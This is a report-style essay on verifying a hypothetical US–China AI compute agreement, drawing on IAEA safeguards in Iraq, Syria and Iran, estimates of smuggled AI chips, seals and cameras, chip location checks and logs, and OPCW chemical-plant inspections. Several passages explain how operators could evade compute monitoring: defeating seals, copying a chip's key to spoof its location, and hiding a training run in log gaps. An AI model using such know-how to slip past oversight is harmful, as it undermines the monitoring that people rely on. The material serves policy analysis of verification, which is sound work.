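Libya was under ordinary safeguards when it bought centrifuge equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The IAEA did not detect the purchases, but American and British intelligence services penetrated the network. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its programme.

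The Agency also missed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and the United States gave the IAEA information about it only the following year. By the time inspectors reached the site, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors' swipe samples still contained particles of processed uranium. The Agency later concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Swipe sampling produced evidence at the site, but inspectors had relied on outside information to find it.

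Neither country had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so these failures are evidence against the older system but only weak evidence of how well the protocol works. There is also a selection problem, because a government that plans to cheat has good reason not to sign. In the running case, the agreement would have to include the stronger rights from the start.

The inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war have the best record. In 2002 American intelligence had concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that most analysts thought were for centrifuges. The IAEA found that the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, and that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible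 indication of a revived nuclear programme in more than 200 inspections. The invasion began two weeks later. American-led investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

Inspectors in Iraq had advantages they can seldom expect elsewhere. The Security Council had authorised them to go anywhere, they had files from years of earlier inspections, and an army was waiting at the border. But national intelligence agencies had spies and satellites and still reached the wrong conclusion, largely because they could not inspect sites themselves. This is a good argument for giving a joint secretariat its own right to visit suspect data centres instead of leaving each state to rely on its own intelligence.

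### Smuggled chips as a hidden stock

For AI, an undeclared site would be a hidden data centre, and undeclared material would be a stock of unregistered chips. Such stocks very probably exist already, because people have been smuggling advanced chips into China for years despite American export controls.

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the country's AI compute. An H100 is about as fast as the slower chip in the running case, and even the low figure would be enough to finish a run at the threshold within weeks if the chips were in one place.

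Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legal supply chains or are unaccounted for. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

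The overlap is somewhat reassuring, but the largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling if 10% is detected as if 80% is. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because that would require knowing about the undetected cases.

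Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Some of the raw evidence is also thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

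Smuggled chips have to be brought together before they form a hidden cluster, and many sellers deal in only dozens or hundreds at a time, with scattered buyers. The larger cases are more worrying. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to roughly 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

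Beijing's first declaration would also be false if it left out smuggled chips, but listing them would help Washington trace the suppliers. An amnesty for chips acquired before the agreement, with no questions about their origin, might be worth the embarrassment it would cause the United States.

### What could replace the swipe?

Computation leaves no physical residue comparable to uranium particles. Once a run is over and the operator has wiped the memory and logs, a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that served customers. Heat and power use can reveal a data centre only while it operates. Inspectors would therefore have to look for lasting evidence in company and government records and in what people remember.

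Trade records are the closest substitute, because two parties usually keep them separately. A smuggler can falsify the papers in one country and still leave a record of the shipment in the other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs records also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a reason to investigate and can't support an accusation on its own.

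Smaller purchases are easier to hide. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, examined about six months of Chinese procurement contracts. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many products. Such contracts can identify an end user, which trade totals can't, but 56 chips are a tiny part of the estimated flow.

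Chip makers could provide the other half of the comparison. If inspectors know how many chips the factories produced, they can subtract those they have located and look for the rest. Epoch AI already estimates Nvidia's output from its published revenue and chip prices, but this method is too rough for inspectors. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock, so a 3% error in the total would be as large as the quantity they were looking for. Factory records list individual chips and would largely remove this problem if both states opened them to inspectors.

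Sellers can also check on their customers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI included the missing 50,000 in its list of suspected diversions but allowed that none may have reached China. What an inspection finds, however, depends on when it takes place. Another order, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still lists those chips as smuggled.

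None of these checks would catch a state that rents its computing power abroad. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because American rules generally permit them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs "Know Your Customer" records, in which cloud companies identify who is using their machines. The running case would need such records in every country with large data centres.

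*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres as a separate problem from the misuse of known ones. The ways it suggests to find them include whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. These need no new technology, so states could start soon. The paper rates their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the data centre and how loyal they are.

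Iraq's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on informants. If each of its 27,000 scientists and workers had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of informing the IAEA in a given year, the Agency could have expected two or three informants a year. But it did not learn of the main programme until after the war. Most of the staff probably knew only their own part of the programme, and they had good reason to fear the government. A data centre needs far fewer staff, and its guards or technicians may not know what the chips are computing.

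A large training run may last only weeks, but a new building for its chips, with its power supply and cooling, usually takes a year or more. The monthly monitor imagined earlier would very probably find the site before any training began. A state could shorten that period by putting smuggled chips into a data centre it already had. If the site was declared, though, inspectors with a right to enter every building on it might find the chips.

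## What do seals and sensors guarantee, and what is lost when they stop?

Inspectors spend only part of the year at most of the sites they check, so they leave behind equipment for what the IAEA calls containment and surveillance. Seals show whether somebody has opened a container or a door, and cameras and detectors record what moves while the inspectors are away. If this record is unbroken, which is called continuity of knowledge, inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit, because a sealed container that held 5 kg of plutonium in March still holds 5 kg in September. By its own count, the IAEA has had more than 23,000 seals, 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors in place around the world.

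### Seals, tags, cameras and detectors

The most common seal is a small copper and brass cap that the IAEA has used since the 1960s. An inspector passes a wire through the lid or latch, puts the ends inside the seal and snaps it shut. The inner surfaces carry unique markings. On a later visit, the inspector looks for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where technicians check that it is the original. The IAEA described this procedure when it presented a newer seal that inspectors can verify on site. It uses about 20,000 of the metal seals a year, each only once, according to its *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. They are simple and robust, but nobody learns that a seal has been opened until an inspector returns, and sometimes not until the seal reaches the laboratory.

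Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal on the spot. In the COBRA type, closing the seal cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, so light passing through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. Inspectors photograph the pattern at the start and compare it with a new photograph on each visit. Electronic seals can also record when they were opened, and inspectors can read them remotely. The IAEA links some of these to video cameras.

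These devices don't keep anyone out, so a seal is useful only if opening it leaves a trace that the host can't repair. Independent laboratories have defeated many types of seal in tests. Specialists writing for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, complained that the IAEA had adopted, with very minor changes, seals designed for use inside the United States. The owner of an American plant normally wants the seal to work, but under a treaty the owner may be trying to defeat it, with months alone in the building and help from a national laboratory.

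A seal shows that a container has stayed shut, while a tag shows that an object is the same one inspectors saw before. A serial number is a poor tag because anybody can copy it. A better tag uses a feature that is very hard to reproduce, such as the pattern of reflective flakes in a patch of clear resin.

Surveillance cameras must take pictures at intervals shorter than the time someone needs to remove the material. If a crane takes an hour to lift a fuel cask, a picture every ten minutes will show several stages of the lift. The camera also digitally signs each picture with a secret key, so inspectors can tell if somebody has changed the picture.

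Unattended radiation monitors record neutrons or gamma rays at places where nuclear material has to pass, and two in a row can show which way it went. According to ESARDA (2021), an association of European safeguards researchers, most of the design requirements for all this equipment follow from its working unattended. For example, the equipment has to keep recording through a power cut and detect interference when no inspector is nearby.

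Inspectors often use a seal and a camera together. If each misses an opening 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both miss it 0.25% of the time. However, the failures may not be independent, because the host controls the building, the lighting and the power supply. Seals can also break by accident. If 1% of 23,000 seals do so in a year, inspectors have 230 breaks to explain, and they may need to measure the contents again each time.

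### Equipment that both sides have to trust

A monitoring device sits on the host's property and collects data for someone else, so each side has different reasons to distrust it. Inspectors need to know that the data are authentic, meaning that they come from the right device, that nobody has altered them, and that the host hasn't shown the sensor a false scene. The host needs to know that the device collects only what the agreement allows, since a camera that gives inspectors authentic pictures could also spy on the host through a hidden transmitter.

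Measures that reassure one side can worry the other. A housing that the host can't open protects the electronics from tampering, but also hides them from the host. Encryption protects the pictures from outsiders, but may also stop the host from checking what leaves the building. Signing the data without encrypting them partly solves this, because the host can read every message but can't change one unnoticed. The problem is worse with devices that measure a secret object and report only yes or no.

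The usual remedy starts with a joint inspection, in which engineers from both sides study the design and software and watch the assembly. Random selection then helps prevent either side from altering a device while holding it alone. For example, the inspectors' side might supply 20 identical monitors. The host picks five at random, takes them apart and never returns them to use. Both sides then draw lots to decide where the other 15 go.

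If the supplier has hidden a transmitter in four of the 20, the host has a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. With only one altered monitor, the chance falls to 25%, but the supplier can't choose where that monitor ends up. Both percentages assume that the host will recognise an alteration when it sees one, which is reasonable for an added antenna but much less so for a small change inside a microchip.

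In 2021, the IAEA had to reassure Iran about the security of its monitoring cameras. That June, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts and the Agency had four cameras. Iran blamed Israel. Iran later showed inspectors what was left of the cameras, but the memory from the destroyed one was missing. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, an idea the Agency rejected. In December 2021, the two sides agreed that Iranian security officials could examine a sample camera, with inspectors present, before the Agency installed new ones. The arrangement got cameras back into the workshop, but inspectors had no images from the intervening months.

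### The 2015 Iran deal

The most ambitious recent use of seals and sensors was under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a July 2015 deal between Iran, six powers and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal aimed to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to make enough fissile material for a bomb, but that year would help only if inspectors noticed a violation early.

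The IAEA installed online enrichment monitors at the Natanz enrichment plant. A detector on the outside of a pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, and a pressure gauge helps determine how much uranium gas is in the pipe. Together they measure enrichment continuously, whereas inspectors previously had to take samples and wait for laboratory results. Electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors within the sites.

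The deal also covered equipment that contains no nuclear material. Centrifuges depend on thin, precisely made rotor tubes and, in some models, flexible joints called bellows. Iran had to declare its stock of these parts and the machines that made them, and let the IAEA monitor production for 20 years. Otherwise it could have put a few hundred unrecorded centrifuges in a tunnel without changing the nuclear material balance at any declared plant.

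Inspectors could ask to visit an undeclared site. If Iran objected, Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to find a solution. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to recommend one, and Iran had three more to carry it out, making 24 in all. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block a visit even if they voted together. Critics thought 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. That might have been long enough to remove documents or small equipment, but uranium particles are much harder to remove.

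The IAEA monitored the full set of commitments from January 2016 to May 2019. The monitoring was sensitive enough to detect in 2016 that Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, had exceeded its 130-tonne limit by less than a tonne. It was also cheap, at €10.4 million a year including the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

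### How the record ended

In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although inspectors had not reported a major violation and their equipment was working. A year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments in stages, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing all of them, along with the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the Agency's cameras continued recording at some sites. They could still produce authentic pictures, but inspectors couldn't see them because Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions.

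In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement, so they could track the uranium there, but they could no longer track centrifuge production. The table draws on the IAEA's September 2025 account.

| What the IAEA was monitoring | Last verified | State of the record |
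| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | The IAEA cannot restore it |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | The IAEA cannot restore it |
| Online enrichment monitor | June 2022 | Iran removed the equipment |
| Stock of enriched uranium | May 2025 | Inspectors need to take a new inventory |

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. That day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The inspectors still haven't seen the new plant.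 The Agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, tried to restore cooperation in Cairo on 9 September 2025 by signing procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. But by 12 November Iran had done nothing to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the Cairo arrangement that day.

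The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a longer war. A memorandum of 17 June between Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, provided for a final deal that would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the IAEA's statute had required this step since the June 2025 finding, and that the board had waited over a year to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

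The IAEA's next report, GOV/2026/63 of 13 November 2026 (published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, 2026), records almost no change. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September and October, but Iran had given the IAEA no access to its other declared facilities and no information about them or the material in them. Grossi urged Iran to consider gradual steps that would let inspectors return. In October he had told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo arrangement could help.

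### What happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium?

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the Agency's "significant quantity". Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%, but it has already done most of the enrichment work.

This figure is less certain than its decimal point suggests. The Agency based it on Iran's declarations, inspections up to 12 June, and estimates from how the plants had been running. A footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The other 8 kg, about a fifth of a significant quantity, was an estimate from the start.

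What happened afterwards is more uncertain. As the bombing began, Iran told the Agency it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Citing national security, it said it would explain these later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. By February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles carried. The Agency and Western governments believe most of the stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

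So 440.9 kg is the last figure in a record that is no longer being updated. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, rightly warns against treating it as a current inventory, or treating the lack of verification as proof of diversion. The IAEA itself concludes that it cannot rule out diversion. Before the strikes, inspectors could have relied on an intact seal to confirm that a cylinder measured in May still held the same uranium in June. Now they would have to find every cylinder and measure its contents.

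Even full access might not settle the question. Suppose inspectors return and find 380 kg. The missing 60.9 kg would contain about 36.5 kg of uranium-235, or one and a half significant quantities. Iran could say the bombing had destroyed or buried it, and inspectors might search a collapsed tunnel for years without proving otherwise. If cameras and seals had been working until the first bomb fell, and inspectors had been given prompt access afterwards, they would have had far fewer explanations to consider.

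Centrifuges are harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can measure the uranium they find and compare it with the last known stock, but they have had no reliable count of centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran presented 5,000 centrifuges, nobody could show whether it had made 5,000 or 6,000. The Agency therefore describes its loss of knowledge about centrifuge production as permanent, but still asks for a new inventory of the uranium.

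### Inspection under threat of attack

Iran claims that pressure for inspections during the war is an attempt to gather intelligence for more attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. It has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, The Times of Israel reported in *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

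The four Western governments reply that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. They add that the IAEA sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting of 19 November.

Iran's argument has some force. An attacker already knows where the large plants are but may not know which tunnel contains the uranium, and the IAEA reports its findings to governments including the United States. Assurances about nuclear safety don't address that danger. But Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and removed the cameras years before the June 2025 strikes. It has also refused visits to the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory, which the strikes didn't damage. The threat of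 attack explains part of Iran's refusal, but much of the rest stems from its earlier quarrel over sanctions and undeclared sites.

Better monitoring equipment probably wouldn't have prevented the war. Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question that cameras and seals can't be used to answer. Brundage still thinks the crisis might have been avoidable if the 2015 deal had survived.

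### Seals in a data centre

Inspectors could use much of this equipment at data centres. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of their 2024 report, they suggest that inspectors count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras, and think governments could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

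Seals suit objects that stay shut, such as a cask of used fuel, but servers need repairs. If 3% of the chips on the 100,000-chip campus fail each year, technicians have to replace about eight a day, opening a sealed server each time. Inspectors could live on site, or let technicians apply new electronic seals in view of a camera. Sealing whole rooms would require fewer seals, but every repair would expose thousands of chips.

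Chips can also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore after four milliseconds must have come from within 600 km. It can't have come from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because that round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

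As with the cryptographic challenges described earlier, a location check is reliable only if nobody can copy the chip's key. MIRI warns that current chips aren't built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. Someone with a stolen key could answer the check from Singapore while the chip trained a model somewhere else. Location checks would help keep a chip register accurate, but neither the checks nor the register can show what a chip computes.

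Inspectors would therefore need activity logs as well. A chip, or a small computer attached to it, could record how much work the chip did each minute and sign the record. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that removing an entry later would break the sequence. The attached computer might be easier to secure than the AI chip because it does much less work. But it would also have to observe the chip reliably, and a host might try to feed it false readings.

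### Why China objects to chips that report back

China has already objected to such features. In May 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring location verification on exported AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could track and disable chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or a remote off switch.

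Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links this episode to a wider Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology, though it quotes no Chinese official. The suspicion could be sincere. An American law would have made chips in China report to an American company or agency, without giving China comparable information about American data centres. A chip that can receive a signed command to report its location might also, with different software, accept a command to stop working.

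In the running case, both countries would be under the same monitoring, and their joint secretariat would receive the data. That removes the one-sidedness, but it still matters who made the device. Chinese engineers could dismantle a random sample of Nvidia chips, but each chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and an alteration to a few thousand would be very hard to find. American engineers would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips.

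A separate monitor would be a better candidate for random selection. The two governments could design it together, each make some of the parts, and use older, simpler components that both can examine. They could also build it without any way to send commands to the AI chip. The monitors would be cheap enough to destroy a few hundred for inspection, but engineers would still have to show that such a simple device could monitor an advanced chip accurately.

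The monitors would create a smaller version of Iran's targeting problem. Large data centres are visible from space, so an attacker would learn little from a list of them, but a good deal from live data showing which one was training an important model. The secretariat could receive this data after a delay, but each day of delay would leave it less time to act.

### A month without a log

If the logs of the 100,000-chip campus stop for a month, the operator could complete a 29-day run on the slower chips, or two 12-day runs on the faster ones, in that time. The seals may still be intact when the logs resume, and the operator can blame the gap on a software fault.

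If a log is missing, inspectors have nothing left to measure again. A missing log is therefore more like the lost record of Iran's centrifuge production than like its uranium, which inspectors could at least look for and weigh. Under a procedure like the Iran deal's, which allowed 24 days to resolve a dispute, the slower campus could complete more than four-fifths of a run before the deadline, and the faster one could complete two runs.

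The gap doesn't have to be continuous, because developers routinely save a model partway through training and resume later. A run on the slower campus could be spread over 29 separate days in a year, so the logs could cover 92% of the year and still miss the entire run. With the faster chips, the logs could cover almost 97% of the year and still miss it.

The agreement could treat every unexplained gap as if the site had been training at full capacity. On the slower campus, one lost day would count as 3.5% of a threshold run and a lost week as 24%. The secretariat could add these up over the year and demand an inspection well before the total reached 100%. It would also want a second record that doesn't depend on the same equipment, such as readings from a jointly sealed electricity meter. The secretariat couldn't use those readings to distinguish training from work for customers, but it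 could use them to test a claim that the chips had been switched off.

From February 2021, Iran had sole possession of its camera recordings, and inspectors depended on its willingness to release them. Logs held only by an AI operator would create the same problem, but the operator could reasonably object to sending detailed logs abroad each day. It could instead send the secretariat a daily digital fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing useful about the work but would expose any later change to the log. The full log would stay on site for inspectors to examine. To prevent an operator from withholding it in a dispute, the agreement would have to treat a log that inspectors can't read as a gap.

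## Can commercial companies be inspected routinely?

In the running case, private companies would own most of the chips and logs, and they have secrets to keep from both competitors and a foreign government. The closest precedent for inspecting them is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. In 2023, its agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), finished verifying the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The OPCW also inspects about 200 chemical plants a year, most of them ordinary businesses that have never made a weapon.

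### A ban based on purpose

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses, which makes it hard for a treaty to just list forbidden poisons. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A list would also miss any poison invented later.

The Convention deals with both problems through the general-purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and the type and quantity fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A company may therefore hold tonnes of phosgene to make plastics, but the same gas in an army's shells would be a chemical weapon.

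The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use the tear gas CS against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. Laboratories have found CS in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin not on any of the Convention's lists. The director-general replied that any chemical used to kill people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

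### What companies have to declare

Inspectors can't judge intentions at thousands of plants, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go, but the ban covers unlisted chemicals too. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as sarin, with a history as weapons and little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be made into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene, that industry uses in large quantities.

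A fourth group consists of plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that these plants are relevant to the treaty because their equipment is versatile.

| Group | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | any production for protective purposes | every declared facility |
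| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Under the treaty's Verification Annex, as reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before they arrive at a Schedule 2 site and may stay for up to 96 hours. For the fourth group, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* specifies 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour visit. The host can agree to a longer stay in both cases, and no site in either group has to accept more than two routine inspections a year.

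Each country also has a yearly limit on inspections of Schedule 3 plants and the fourth group combined. The limit is three inspections plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those two groups, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive up to 20.

### One inspection, step by step

Risk partly determines whether OPCW staff inspect a plant that makes, for example, 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. They consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much the plant can produce and how easily it could be converted to make weapons. They vary the timing so that the company can't predict the visit. For plants in the fourth group, a computer makes the selection by weighted lottery.

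The OPCW notifies the government, whose national authority for the Convention alerts the company and usually sends escorts. When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff brief them on the site, its safety rules and what it makes. The inspectors then follow the chemical from the delivery of ingredients, through the feed pipes and reaction vessels (which they see from the outside), to storage and waste treatment.

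The inspectors also check the company's records against its declaration. If the company made 40 tonnes, sold 37 and has three more tonnes in store than a year earlier, the account balances. But if it bought enough ingredients for 50 tonnes, the inspectors will ask what happened to the extra ingredients. In the fourth group, the inspectors see records only if they and the host government agree that it would help.

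The inspectors may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They present their preliminary findings in a debriefing at the end of the visit and later write a report, which the government can comment on.

### Software that hides the rest of the recipe

A chemical sample can reveal a company's trade secrets. The inspectors' portable equipment vaporises the sample and sends it through a long, thin tube, from which different compounds emerge at different times. A mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of masses identifies the compound, so a chemist who saw all the patterns could work out much of what the plant was making and how.

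The OPCW addresses this by running the analysis software in a "blinded" mode. The program checks each pattern, and the time the compound emerged, against a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows the inspectors only the matches. At the end of 2024, the OPCW's database held mass spectrometry data for 4,711 chemicals, according to its annual report (OPCW, 2025). But the program can't identify a new poison that is missing from the library.

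A similar program could read the full logs of a data centre and report only whether any job, or group of linked jobs, had exceeded the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. This would protect the model's design and training data. But no software could do its job while hiding the date and size of an AI company's largest training run, which are valuable secrets that the running case requires the company to declare. An honest chemical company does not have this problem, because it has no trade secret about sarin and so loses nothing when the software looks for it.

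### What do 200 inspections a year find?

At the end of 2024, members had declared 5,502 industrial sites, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The table compares these sites with the inspections in 2025.

| Group | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval at this rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
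| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and has not fully recovered. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. But in March 2026 the director-general warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent inspectors from completing that year's programme.

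The 200 inspections in 2024 left no recorded uncertainties about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Three plants turned out not to be subject to inspection because of mistakes in their declarations. Inspectors used sampling and analysis in only six inspections.

These results offer limited reassurance. If 95 of the 4,441 plants in the fourth group had been making weapons, a random selection of 137, the number inspected in 2024, would still have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. Inspectors who relied on a tour and paperwork might also have missed a violation at a plant they visited. Routine inspections also don't cover undeclared sites, and in Syria, special missions found the evidence of undeclared weapons work.

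Inspections do improve the quality of declarations, which still contain many discrepancies after more than 25 years of practice. Governments reported 807 international transfers of scheduled chemicals above the declaration threshold for 2023, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, about 70%. Two governments that had just started exchanging figures on AI chips should expect many mismatches at first, and would be wise not to treat each one as cheating.

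### Why chemical companies agreed

Chemical manufacturers' trade associations advised the Convention's negotiators for years instead of fighting the treaty, and helped to shape the rules on declarations and inspections. From the late 1980s, governments also held trial inspections at working plants, where companies could see what inspectors would ask for and negotiators could learn which requests threatened trade secrets.

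The treaty also gives companies legal protection. Its Confidentiality Annex restricts what inspectors may do with the information they collect, and the annex is as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW takes confidentiality seriously enough that its published reports still call one of the eight countries that declared stockpiles "a State Party", because that country asked not to be named.

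A company mostly deals with its own government. In Britain, the national authority is part of an ordinary ministry and handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. This is less alarming for a company than answering directly to an international agency that includes foreign rivals.

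American manufacturers also had a commercial reason to lobby the Senate to ratify. Since 2000, the Convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so a company whose government stayed out would have lost customers.

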